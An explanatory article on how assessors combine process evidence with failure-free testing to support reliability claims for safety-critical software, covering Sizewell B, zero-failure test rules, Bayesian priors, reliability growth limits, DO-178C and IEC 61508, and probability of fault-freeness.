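# Combining process evidence with limited failure-free operation in reliability claims

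## What does a reliability claim say, and what evidence is offered for it?

Some engineered systems, such as reactor shutdown systems, aircraft flight controls and railway signalling, have to fail so rarely that no practical programme of tests could confirm that they do. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to judge whether it is reliable enough, normally from two kinds of evidence. Failure-free operation is a period of testing or real use in which nobody observed a failure of the kind in question. Process evidence concerns how a team designed, built and checked the system. Assessors have combined the two for decades, mostly by informal judgement. Researchers have tried to formalise the combination mathematically, and people who assess automated vehicles and AI models now face the same problem.

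Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through licensing in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system is about 100,000 lines of software that must shut the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. The original requirement was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than one in ten thousand. The pfd is the chance that a system fails on a single demand from the plant, drawn from its real pattern of use. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. Engineers then went back to the plant's safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They found that one in a thousand would do, partly because a simpler hard-wired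 backup could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted this.

The evidence available for the licensing decision was good but incomplete. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the static analysis (examination of the code without running it) as the largest of its type ever attempted, but some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analysed. The tests were intensive, but they were not statistically representative of the demands the reactor would make, so nobody could derive a failure probability directly from them. Representative testing came only after licensing, and it did support a failure probability of one in a thousand at high confidence. At the time of the decision, the experts had no agreed way to work out how much a large successful test run should add to their confidence once they also knew that the static analysis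 had found no problems.

### What regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have since written down the evidence they expect. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), agreed by eleven regulators and technical bodies, lists the characteristics of the product, the quality of the development process the team actually followed, and the competence of the staff. For existing software, convincing operating experience may also help. The task force considers its positions applicable to artificial intelligence and machine learning proposed for use in a nuclear plant.

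Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) divides the evidence another way in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors. ONR asks first for "production excellence", which is largely process evidence: recognised design standards, a quality management system, and a test programme that covers every function. It then asks for "independent confidence-building", in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software and the supplier's testing, preferably by different methods. Statistical testing can count towards either part.

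Under the guide, inspectors should credit a computer-based system with a pfd no better than about 0.3, which means failure on three demands in ten, unless the operator makes a robust case. With the strongest case available today, the limit is 0.0001. Standards, checking and testing have to justify the whole of that 3,000-fold difference.

### Why software with fixed faults still has a failure probability

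A program does not wear out. If it fails on some input, it will fail every time the exact circumstances recur, until somebody removes the fault. Bishop and his co-authors recall discussions some thirty years earlier in which software experts concluded from this that software fails "systematically" and that it was meaningless to talk about its reliability.

The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a shutdown program mishandles one combination of readings, such as a pressure spike within a second of a sensor reset, and gets everything else right. Nothing in the program is random, but whether it fails on the next demand depends on whether that combination occurs, which nobody knows in advance. If the combination makes up one demand in 5,000, the program's pfd is 0.0002. Littlewood adds that some design faults seem random even on close inspection, because the failure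 depends on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing.

The probabilities with which different inputs or situations arise in real use form the operational profile. Write Q(x) for the probability of input x. The pfd is then the sum of Q(x) over all the inputs on which the program fails:

pfd = Σ Q(x), for x in the set of failing inputs

The code determines which inputs belong to that set, and the environment determines Q. In a plant where the awkward combination is twice as common, the same program has a pfd of 0.0004. A reliability figure therefore always applies to a program in a particular environment, although engineers talk loosely of "the reliability of the software". Littlewood knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

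To measure a pfd by testing, testers therefore need many test cases, drawn in proportion to the operational profile. They also need an oracle, which decides whether each output was correct and may be a person, a second program or a simulation of the plant. ONR warns its inspectors that an oracle can be hard to build. It adds that no test may influence the result of another and that the system must start every test in the same state.

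The pfd suits equipment that operates only in an emergency. Equipment that works continuously, such as a flight control computer, needs a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists other measures, including the probability of completing a mission without failure and the fraction of time a service is unavailable. The danger from a flight control failure is greatest at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe it better than a rate per hour.

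### A level and a confidence in it

The pfd captures uncertainty about the world, which statisticians call aleatory: nobody can predict which demand will come next. There is also epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knows the true value of the pfd. Bishop and colleagues thought software engineers had long neglected this second kind. Evidence can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. An assessor who learned everything about the sensor-reset fault would know that the pfd was exactly 0.0002, but still could not tell whether tomorrow's demand would cause a failure.

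A reliability claim needs both a level, such as "the pfd is below one in a thousand", and the assessor's confidence, which is the probability they assign to that statement being true. Doubt is one minus the confidence. In a standard example given by Bishop et al., a system that handles 4,602 representative demands without failure supports the claim that the pfd is below one in a thousand with 99% confidence, which leaves a doubt of 1%.

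A pfd and a confidence level each mean little without the other. Supporting a pfd of one in ten thousand at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests, according to ONR's guide, while 50% confidence takes about 7,000. An engineer could write "pfd = 0.0001" after either set of tests. ONR expects 95–99% confidence when an operator justifies a safety system, but accepts a "best estimate" at 50% confidence as an input to the plant-wide calculation of accident risk.

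The same arithmetic helps explain a disagreement over the UK EPR, a reactor design that EDF and AREVA submitted for British approval. They proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the protection system, with 50,000 on a simulator as a possible research activity. In *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the regulator, ONR, still expected 50,000, along with static analysis and a check on the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. If every test passes, 5,000 tests are about enough to support a claim of one in a thousand at 99% confidence, but they give just under 40% confidence in a claim of one in ten thousand.

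At Sizewell B nobody had stated the second number, the confidence in the accepted figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, it remained unclear how confident the assessor was, how confident the regulator needed to be to sign off, and how the figure could be used in later calculations once someone was "sufficiently confident" in it. When they wrote, IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety electronics, set bands of failure probability and required stricter practices for the stricter bands, but gave no guidance on how much confidence those practices justified.

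The 99% figure assumes that the oracle never errs and that the test cases follow the operational profile. An assessor who is unsure of either should be less than 99% confident. Assumption doubt is the probability that an assumption under an argument is false. It is much harder to calculate than the effect of running more tests, and assessors usually rely on expert judgement to estimate it.

### How a belief changes after a clean record

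Bayes' theorem lets an assessor combine process evidence with the operating record. Process evidence can inform the prior, which is the assessor's set of beliefs about the pfd before taking the operating record into account. The assessor multiplies the prior probability of each possible pfd by the probability of the observed record if that pfd were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior, the assessor's beliefs after taking the record into account.

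Take an invented case with only two possibilities. Either the shutdown system is good, with a pfd of one in ten thousand, or it is bad, with a pfd of one in a hundred. Assessor A has studied the development history and gives the good version a probability of 90%. Assessor B finds the same history unimpressive and gives it 50%. The system then meets 100 demands without failing. A good system would do that with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, about 0.990. A bad one would manage it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.366. For A, the posterior probability that the system is good is

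(0.90 × 0.990) / (0.90 × 0.990 + 0.10 × 0.366) ≈ 0.96

| Clean demands | A's confidence that the system is good | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 73% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The two assessors judged the development history differently, but after 500 failure-free demands they practically agree, because a bad system would almost certainly have failed by then.

The question is harder if the possibilities are a pfd of one in ten thousand and a pfd of one in a million, with B again at 50% on each. The chance of 500 demands without a failure is about 0.951 in the first case and 0.9995 in the second, so such a record raises B's belief in the better system only from 50% to 51%. That belief still rests almost entirely on whatever justified the prior.

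Real assessors do not choose between two values. The pfd could be any number p between 0 and 1, and a curve f(p) describes the prior. After n clean demands the posterior is

f(p | n clean demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) / ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ f(q) dq

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and only does the rescaling. The factor (1 − p)ⁿ is everything the clean record contributes. It crushes the large values of p and hardly touches any value well below 1/n. Littlewood and Strigini drew the consequence for the most demanding requirements: since feasible testing yields so little information there, an assessor who ends with very high confidence must have started with very strong beliefs, and those need a scientific foundation. There is a practical snag as well. Experts find it hard to state even one or two points on the curve f(p), let alone all of it.

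### The range of requirements

How much this matters depends on the level that a system has to reach, and the levels in use differ enormously.

| System | Required level | Equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B primary protection system, as accepted | pfd of 10⁻³ | 1 failure in 1,000 demands | Bishop and colleagues |
| The same system, as first specified | pfd of 10⁻⁴ | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Bishop and colleagues |
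| US air traffic control computer | unavailable less than 10⁻⁷ of the time | about 3 seconds a year | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Critical functions on civil airliners | 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 1 failure in about 114,000 years of running | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 10⁻¹² failures per hour | 1 failure in about 114 million years of running | Littlewood and Strigini |

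A pfd and an hourly rate are not directly comparable, because the harm from a protection system's failures also depends on how often the plant needs it. At one demand a year, a pfd of one in a thousand means an average of one failure to respond every thousand years. Even so, an extensive test programme can demonstrate the nuclear figures but not those at the bottom of the table. A failure rate below about one in ten million per hour is called ultra-high reliability.

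Littlewood and Strigini show that one failure in a billion hours is a fairly ordinary demand for a system used across a whole fleet. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of suffering at least one such failure over a 30-year life, which implies some 100 million flying hours, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. The system is also likely to be one of many critical systems on board, each with its own chance of failing, so a much looser requirement would be difficult to defend.

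The airliner requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults. They thought this exemption unreasonable. They argued that if engineers quantify the rest of the risk, software needs a numerical target too, along with a rigorous demonstration that the system meets it.

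## How much can failure-free operation show on its own?

The most direct way to demonstrate that a system meets a numerical target is to run it under realistic conditions and count the failures. For a critical system, everyone hopes the count will be zero. Calculating how strongly a count of zero supports the claim that the system meets its target takes only a few lines of algebra.

### The zero-failure rule

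Suppose a system has a pfd of p, and that the outcome of one demand has no bearing on the next. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor wants to claim that p is below some limit p₀. If the claim is false, p is p₀ or more, and the chance of seeing n clean demands is at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ. In classical statistics the assessor may make the claim at 99% confidence once that chance is no more than 1%:

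(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which means n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p₀)

For p₀ = 0.001 the right-hand side comes to 4,602.87, so the system has to handle 4,603 demands without failure.

Bishop and colleagues gave the figure as 4,602. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, get this number from a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior, Bayes' theorem gives the following after n clean demands:

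P(p < p₀) = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

The exponent is n + 1, so the uniform prior is worth exactly one extra clean demand.

The two 99% figures are almost the same size but mean different things. The Bayesian figure is the probability that this system's pfd is below 0.001. The classical figure describes the method: if assessors used it many times, 99% of the limits they calculated would lie above the true pfd. The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks, because it gives a probability of only 0.001 to the pfd being below 0.001. The assessor therefore starts out almost certain that the system is not good enough.

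When p₀ is small, ln(1 − p₀) is approximately −p₀, so the requirement becomes about 4.6/p₀ failure-free demands at 99% confidence, or 3/p₀ at 95%. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives these multiples as IEC 61508 uses them. They also work for continuous operation, because the probability that a system with failure rate λ runs for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Miles can replace hours, as they do in the debate about automated vehicles.

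| Claim | Clean operation for 95% confidence | Clean operation for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻³ | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | about 3,400 years | about 5,200 years |
| fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | about 34,000 years | about 52,000 years |
| fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | about 340,000 years | about 525,000 years |

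Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more testing, while making the reliability target ten times stricter takes ten times as much. These figures hold only if the tests are independent and representative and the oracle is reliable.

### What one failure costs

If the system fails once, the assessor has to work with the chance of seeing at most one failure in n demands:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

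The first term covers no failures and the second covers exactly one. Setting their sum to 1% requires about 6.6/p₀ demands instead of 4.6/p₀. For a pfd below 0.001, that is 6,636 demands classically and 6,635 with the uniform prior. Two failures raise the Bayesian requirement to 8,402 demands, and nine raise it to 18,778.

Littlewood and Wright took up the question because of a real test. A utility had volunteered to put a reactor's protection software through 5,000 simulated demands, but nobody had settled what should happen if the software failed on one of them. The regulator would certainly insist that the fault be removed. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as completely new and repeat the test. This looked cautious because it gave the software no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

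Littlewood and Wright showed that the proposal is too lenient when the failure comes early. The repaired software should have to handle another 5,635 demands without failing if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, and 6,634 if it came on the first. The original test is long enough only if the failure came on the 2,033rd demand or later. Allowing unlimited retries is worse, because any system will pass eventually. A system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

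Littlewood and Wright also doubted that a limit on the pfd was the right requirement, because an operator wants to know whether the system will get through the coming years without failing. Under the uniform prior, a system that has just passed the 4,602-demand test still has an 18% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 demands. If the regulator sets that 18% as the limit instead, one failure raises the total to 9,681 demands. Even if the failure came on the last demand of the original test, the system would face a further 5,079, more than it faced at the start. Littlewood and Wright preferred this kind of requirement for safety-critical systems because a failure always makes the next test harder.

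### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked the operator's question about systems that run continuously: after t₀ hours without a failure, how long will the system keep going? They described the assessor's prior beliefs about the failure rate λ with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b:

f(λ) ∝ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

This family makes the updating very simple. The chance of t₀ clean hours at rate λ is e^(−λt₀), and multiplying the prior by it just turns b into b + t₀. To find the chance R(t) of surviving a further t hours, the assessor averages e^(−λt) over the updated beliefs:

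R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

It remains to choose a and b for somebody who knows nothing about the system. Large values represent beliefs that rest on a lot of data, so the obvious choice is to put both close to zero. Unfortunately, when there have been no failures, the resulting curve has an infinite area under it and yields no usable probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini therefore used a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely and amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula shrinks to

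R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. That is little assurance for a critical system. An assessor who wants a median time to failure of a billion hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. By the same formula, a 99% chance of surviving the next year requires 99 failure-free years.

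Littlewood and Strigini conceded that a flat prior is unrealistic, because assessors usually know something about how a system was developed. They therefore asked what an assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test without failure, that a system meets a required median time to failure of one million hours. One prior that works has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Under that prior, the system had a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test and 50% after it. Under another, with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance was already 49.9% before the test. In both cases the assessor was almost as confident before the test as after it.

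A short test is worth somewhat more to an assessor who thinks the system is either poor or superb, with little in between. With a prior of a = 0.1003 and b = 1, for example, the assessor starts by giving the system a 50% chance of failing within the first 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of surviving a million. The clean test rules out the early failure and doubles the 25% to 50%. But the assessor still needs a reason for the initial 25%, which the test does not provide.

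### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They considered life testing, in which testers run copies of a system until some number of them fail. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives it a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If r is the number of failures the testers wait for and n is the number of copies, the expected length of the test is

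10¹⁰ × r / n hours

With one copy, the wait for a single failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, it is still 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought such systems would rarely be cheap enough to test more than ten copies. With ten, the wait is 114,000 years.

Testers could conclude little from a single failure. Suppose they design the test so that a system that meets the requirement has only a 5% chance of being rejected. If they stop at the first failure, a system ten times worse than required still has a better than even chance of passing. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but the test would take 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system. A zero-failure test at 99% confidence would take about 525 years with the same number of copies.

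### Why finding and fixing faults does not close the gap

In practice, tests do turn up failures, and engineers repair the faults responsible. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become after all the repairs. If assessors could trust such a model, they would not have to start counting from zero after every repair. Littlewood and Strigini judged that these models often do give accurate predictions, but only for fairly modest levels of reliability. They illustrated the difficulty with test data from a command and control system:

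| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen the same pattern in their own work.

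Faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures, and those that cause failures most often show up first. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every 100 hours on average and another that causes one every 10,000 hours. Testers will probably find the first within days, and removing it lowers the failure rate by 0.01 per hour. The second takes a hundred times as long to find, and removing it lowers the rate by only a hundredth as much. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

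Repairs can also introduce new faults. Most growth models assume that every repair works, or that the occasional bad one averages out. That assumption is not good enough for a safety-critical system, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure, which leads back to the zero-failure rule. For the same reason, Littlewood and Wright gave no credit for removing a fault. Nobody knows how much that fault had contributed to the total chance of failure, and it may have been very little.

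Butler and Finelli worked out what would happen if a reliability growth model held perfectly up to ultra-high reliability levels. They used data from Nagel and Skrivan (1982), who had found that the logarithm of a program's failure rate fell almost linearly as they corrected more errors. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking software, reports roughly the same pattern.

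One of Nagel and Skrivan's programs failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the straight line that Butler and Finelli fitted to these figures, each correction cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. They require a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which at ten inputs a second means at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches that level after 23 corrections, but the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. At the same rate, testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Across the six programs in the data, the estimated time to find the last fault ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

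The required testing time depends mainly on the target failure rate. Extending a line through six points across eleven orders of magnitude is fairly open to objection, but a different curve would not change the answer much. Whatever the curve's shape, the last fault that testers have to remove causes failures at a rate somewhat above the permitted level, so finding it takes nearly as long as observing a failure at that level. A steeper curve helps only a little, since the wait is 45,000 years even for the program that improved fastest.

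Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, avoid the problem of choosing a curve by calculating the worst case. Suppose a fault causes failures at rate φ, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−φt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is φe^(−φt). This is small if φ is large, because the engineers have almost certainly removed the fault, and also if φ is small, because the fault hardly matters. It is greatest when φ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. For a program that started with N faults,

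expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N / (et)

An assessor with an estimate of N can use this bound before testing starts. But it falls only in inverse proportion to t. For a program with a single fault, the bound takes about 42,000 years of operation to reach one failure in a billion hours, and with ten faults it takes ten times as long.

### Systems that can be tested faster than real time

There is one class of systems for which testers can escape these enormous times. A protection system may act only once a year, but testers with a simulator can present the next demand as soon as they have checked the response to the last. Butler and Finelli included this case in their analysis. If a system receives K inputs an hour, a mission lasts t hours, P is the permitted chance of failure per mission and each test takes R hours, then

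expected test time ≈ R × K × t / P

For their ten-hour mission and one-in-a-billion requirement, with each test taking a tenth of a second, they calculated the following times:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli thought the lower rows too optimistic. Slow systems usually do more computing for each input, so a tenth of a second is unrealistic, and somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. Testers also cannot choose how often a system receives inputs. Flight controls receive ten or more a second, and that rate is hard to reduce. Adding a growth model does not make testing practical for the intermediate cases either. For a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time,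 the wait for the last fault was between 19 and 66 years.

Failure-free testing is much more practical for reactor protection, because real demands are rare and the target can be as modest as Sizewell B's one in a thousand. If each simulated demand took an hour, a single simulator could run 4,603 of them in a little over six months. Testing becomes impractical at the strictest targets. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the protection system of the proposed UK EPR had to achieve a pfd of one in a billion. That would take 4.6 billion failure-free demands, or 525,000 years on the same simulator.

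The 2011 article looks back on the debate after about twenty years. It reaffirms the original basic message, but says that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The number of tests then matters less, and other doubts matter more, especially whether the oracle and the test equipment are completely trustworthy. Suppose an assessor has a 2% doubt about the oracle and can claim nothing if the oracle is wrong. A test that would otherwise give 99% confidence then gives only 97%, and no amount of further testing can raise it above 98%.

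Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that they had set no fixed limit on the pfd anyone could demonstrate, although other writers had often credited them with one, typically 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They thought it would be absurd to apply one limit to every system, because what an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They said that if they rewrote the 1993 paper, the main change would probably be to give more weight to confidence and to the uncertainty about whether a claim is true.

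## What does the way software was built say about how often it will fail?

Testing cannot show that software meets the strictest reliability targets, so industries that depend on critical software also regulate how developers build it. IEC 61508 covers safety electronics in general, and the DO-178 series covers aircraft software. Both require more stringent methods where a failure would do more harm, but neither offers a way to calculate how often the resulting software will fail.

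### Methods graded by the consequences of failure

An aircraft manufacturer first works out what would happen if a function such as flight control or fuel management failed. Failure includes malfunction and unintended action, which are often more serious than a loss of function, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The consequences of failure determine which of five levels the software is assigned. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, explains in its *DO-178C Guidance* that the level determines how rigorous development and testing must be.

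At the most critical level, developers have to meet a testing criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and either the temperature is high or the operator has pressed a button. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough. These tests are good at finding mistakes in the logic, but developers don't draw them from the operational profile, so we can't infer anything definite about the pfd from passing them.

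The committee behind DO-178 examined techniques for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification and found none that deserved enough confidence. The document therefore "does not state post-verification software error requirements in these terms", according to a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote from the 1985 edition and a 1992 draft of its successor. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that a very low failure probability is required but, since nobody can prove that a product achieves it, certifiers fall back on a method that is not sufficient.

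Certification authorities now use DO-178C, which rests on much the same reasoning. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* says there is still no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors, so the industry relies on processes for finding and removing them. The company's guidance page nevertheless lists failure rates beside DO-178C's five levels, and a reader could easily conclude that following the prescribed practices achieves those rates.

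Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions will keep the failure rate below a particular threshold. The precautions may well reduce the number of faults, but even an exact count of the remaining faults would not give a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. IEC 61508 makes it easy to infer such a threshold from the precautions taken, because its safety integrity levels are bands of failure probability.

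The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* page gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1. The new text distinguishes more clearly between the integrity level a system needs and the capability its developers have achieved. It also covers staff competence and assessor independence more fully. These changes are sensible, but they do not show how much any practice lowers the failure rate.

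The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) warns of a culture in which suppliers follow a standard and then claim the required dependability without direct evidence that the product has it. The council preferred goal-based assurance, in which developers state what the system must achieve, choose their own methods, and show how the resulting evidence supports the claim.

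### A ceiling on what anyone may claim

British nuclear regulators dealt with the missing calculation by limiting how low a pfd could be claimed. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft guide from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, under which the assumed pfd of safety-critical software could never be below 0.0001. ONR's guide, reissued in December 2023 without technical changes, still has this limit.

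The next major review of the guide is due in December 2026. A research project for ONR has already examined 52 documents on digital control systems in nuclear and other high-risk industries to suggest improvements. Its topics included how safety cases credit software reliability.

The cap of one failure in 10,000 demands limits how much the designers of a plant may rely on one piece of software. It is not based on any measurement showing that good practice can do no better. If designers need a lower figure, they have to add a separate safety system, so no single program has to be ultra-reliable. Some industries attached labels such as "10⁻⁹ probability of failure" to their systems without much thought about the evidence needed. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) thought a well-founded claim of better than 10⁻⁴ would be more useful.

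### Counting a method's earlier successes

A developer might reasonably say: we have built ten systems this way and they all worked, so you can trust the eleventh. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much trust that record deserves. They treated each project as an independent trial in which the method succeeds with the same unknown probability p. Success means that the product meets its reliability requirement, however strict. An assessor who knows nothing about the method treats all values of p as equally likely. After n successes in n projects, the expected chance of success next time is

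E(p) = ∫ p × pⁿ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will be a disappointment. To reach 99%, the developer needs 98 successes in a row.

As with failure-free testing, the method's record adds little for an assessor who already thinks highly of the method. Someone who is 99% confident after 98 successes is only 99.01% confident after the next one. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that such high opinions are usually justified, since software engineers have long made strong claims for particular methods without much evidence.

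Even these modest figures are probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. A manufacturer that has built several automatic landing systems may want credit for them when it builds a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The company, the tools and the industry are the same, but the problem is different, and nobody has a measure of how much that matters. The National Research Council points out that a factory can judge its process by sampling the items it produces because they are practically identical, whereas software engineers rarely produce the same thing twice.

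The calculation also assumes that the earlier products succeeded. If success means fewer than one failure in a billion hours, hardly anyone can know this. Running a product for 100,000 hours without failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 hours. Ten products with such records may all have missed the target by a factor of thousands.

### The service record

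Critical software has nonetheless performed very well in use, and a fair account of process evidence has to explain that. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini collected some of the few published figures. Measurements on some control and monitoring systems gave a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for functions that might affect safety. AT&T's 4ESS telephone switches were out of service for less than two hours in 40 years, from all causes.

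One analysis of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records estimated avionics software failure rates at between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The estimate is tentative because trustworthy data were extremely hard to extract from the records. The average rate for all certified avionics is presumably lower, since the analysis covers only systems whose failures had led the FAA to issue an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to correct an unsafe condition.

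In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) mention the flight controls of Airbus fleets, which have flown an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure. But even 100 million failure-free hours would only support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about thirty times the maximum rate allowed for airliners.

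It is much harder to say how much of this success is due to the development process. The telephone switches relied on extensive redundancy and automatic recovery from errors. Airbus flight controls use several versions of the software, written differently so that one may work when another fails. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the software may hardly ever have failed, or that this diversity may have prevented some failures from causing accidents. There is also no obvious comparison group, because regulators do not certify airliners with carelessly written flight control software.

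Data linking particular development practices to failures in the field are missing. Littlewood and Strigini thought it common sense that poor procedures are unlikely to produce highly reliable software. But they found little or no evidence of how much good procedures help, and noted that good procedures sometimes produce very unreliable software. They expected that even extensive data would show results too varied to support strong conclusions about one new product. Seven years later, the National Research Council judged that better processes can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability.

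Process evidence is more useful for rejecting a system than for estimating its reliability. A chaotic development history gives an assessor good reason to refuse a strong claim, but an orderly one doesn't show how often the software will fail. Assessors also need process evidence to make use of other evidence. For example, the National Research Council says it can show that the software in the field is the same software that the engineers tested and analysed. Without good records of versions and changes, a long failure-free test may have been run on different software from what is in use.

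### Process evidence as a reason to believe there are no faults

Strigini and Povyakalo think process evidence supports the claim that a program may be fault-free, and that assessors have been wrong to use it for claims about how often the program will fail. A fault-free program is one with no fault that could cause the failures in question. Reviews, proofs and coverage tests aim to prevent faults or to find and remove them, so when they go well, the natural conclusion is that the program may have none left. They do not measure how often a remaining fault would cause a failure, which depends on the operational profile. Assessors can express their confidence that a program is fault-free as a probability. Zhao and colleagues, who call such a program "perfect", say the assurance work behind DO-178B is best understood as support for this kind of claim.

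A claim that software has no faults may also be easier to believe than a claim of a tiny failure rate. As Zhao and colleagues explain, claiming one failure in a billion hours seems to imply that the program is too complex to be free of faults, so the assessor must accept that those faults almost never cause failures. A claim of fault-freeness can rest on the design being simple enough for the developers to have got it right.

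Suppose an assessor gives probability F to a program being fault-free. Let S(t) be the chance that the program survives t demands if it does contain faults. Then

P(no failure in t demands) = F + (1 − F) × S(t) ≥ F

A fault-free program never fails, so its term equals F however large t becomes. The other term cannot be negative, so F is a lower bound on the chance of surviving any period of operation.

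Claims about the probability of fault-freeness are especially useful for long-lived systems. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. For a 90% chance of surviving them all, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) must be no higher than about 0.00001, and testers would need about 460,000 failure-free demands to show this at 99% confidence. A 90% probability of fault-freeness gives the same assurance. If the system will face a million demands, the permitted pfd falls by a factor of 100, but the required probability of fault-freeness stays at 90%.

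The claim also depends less on the environment than a pfd does, because a fault-free program stays fault-free as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses do not change.

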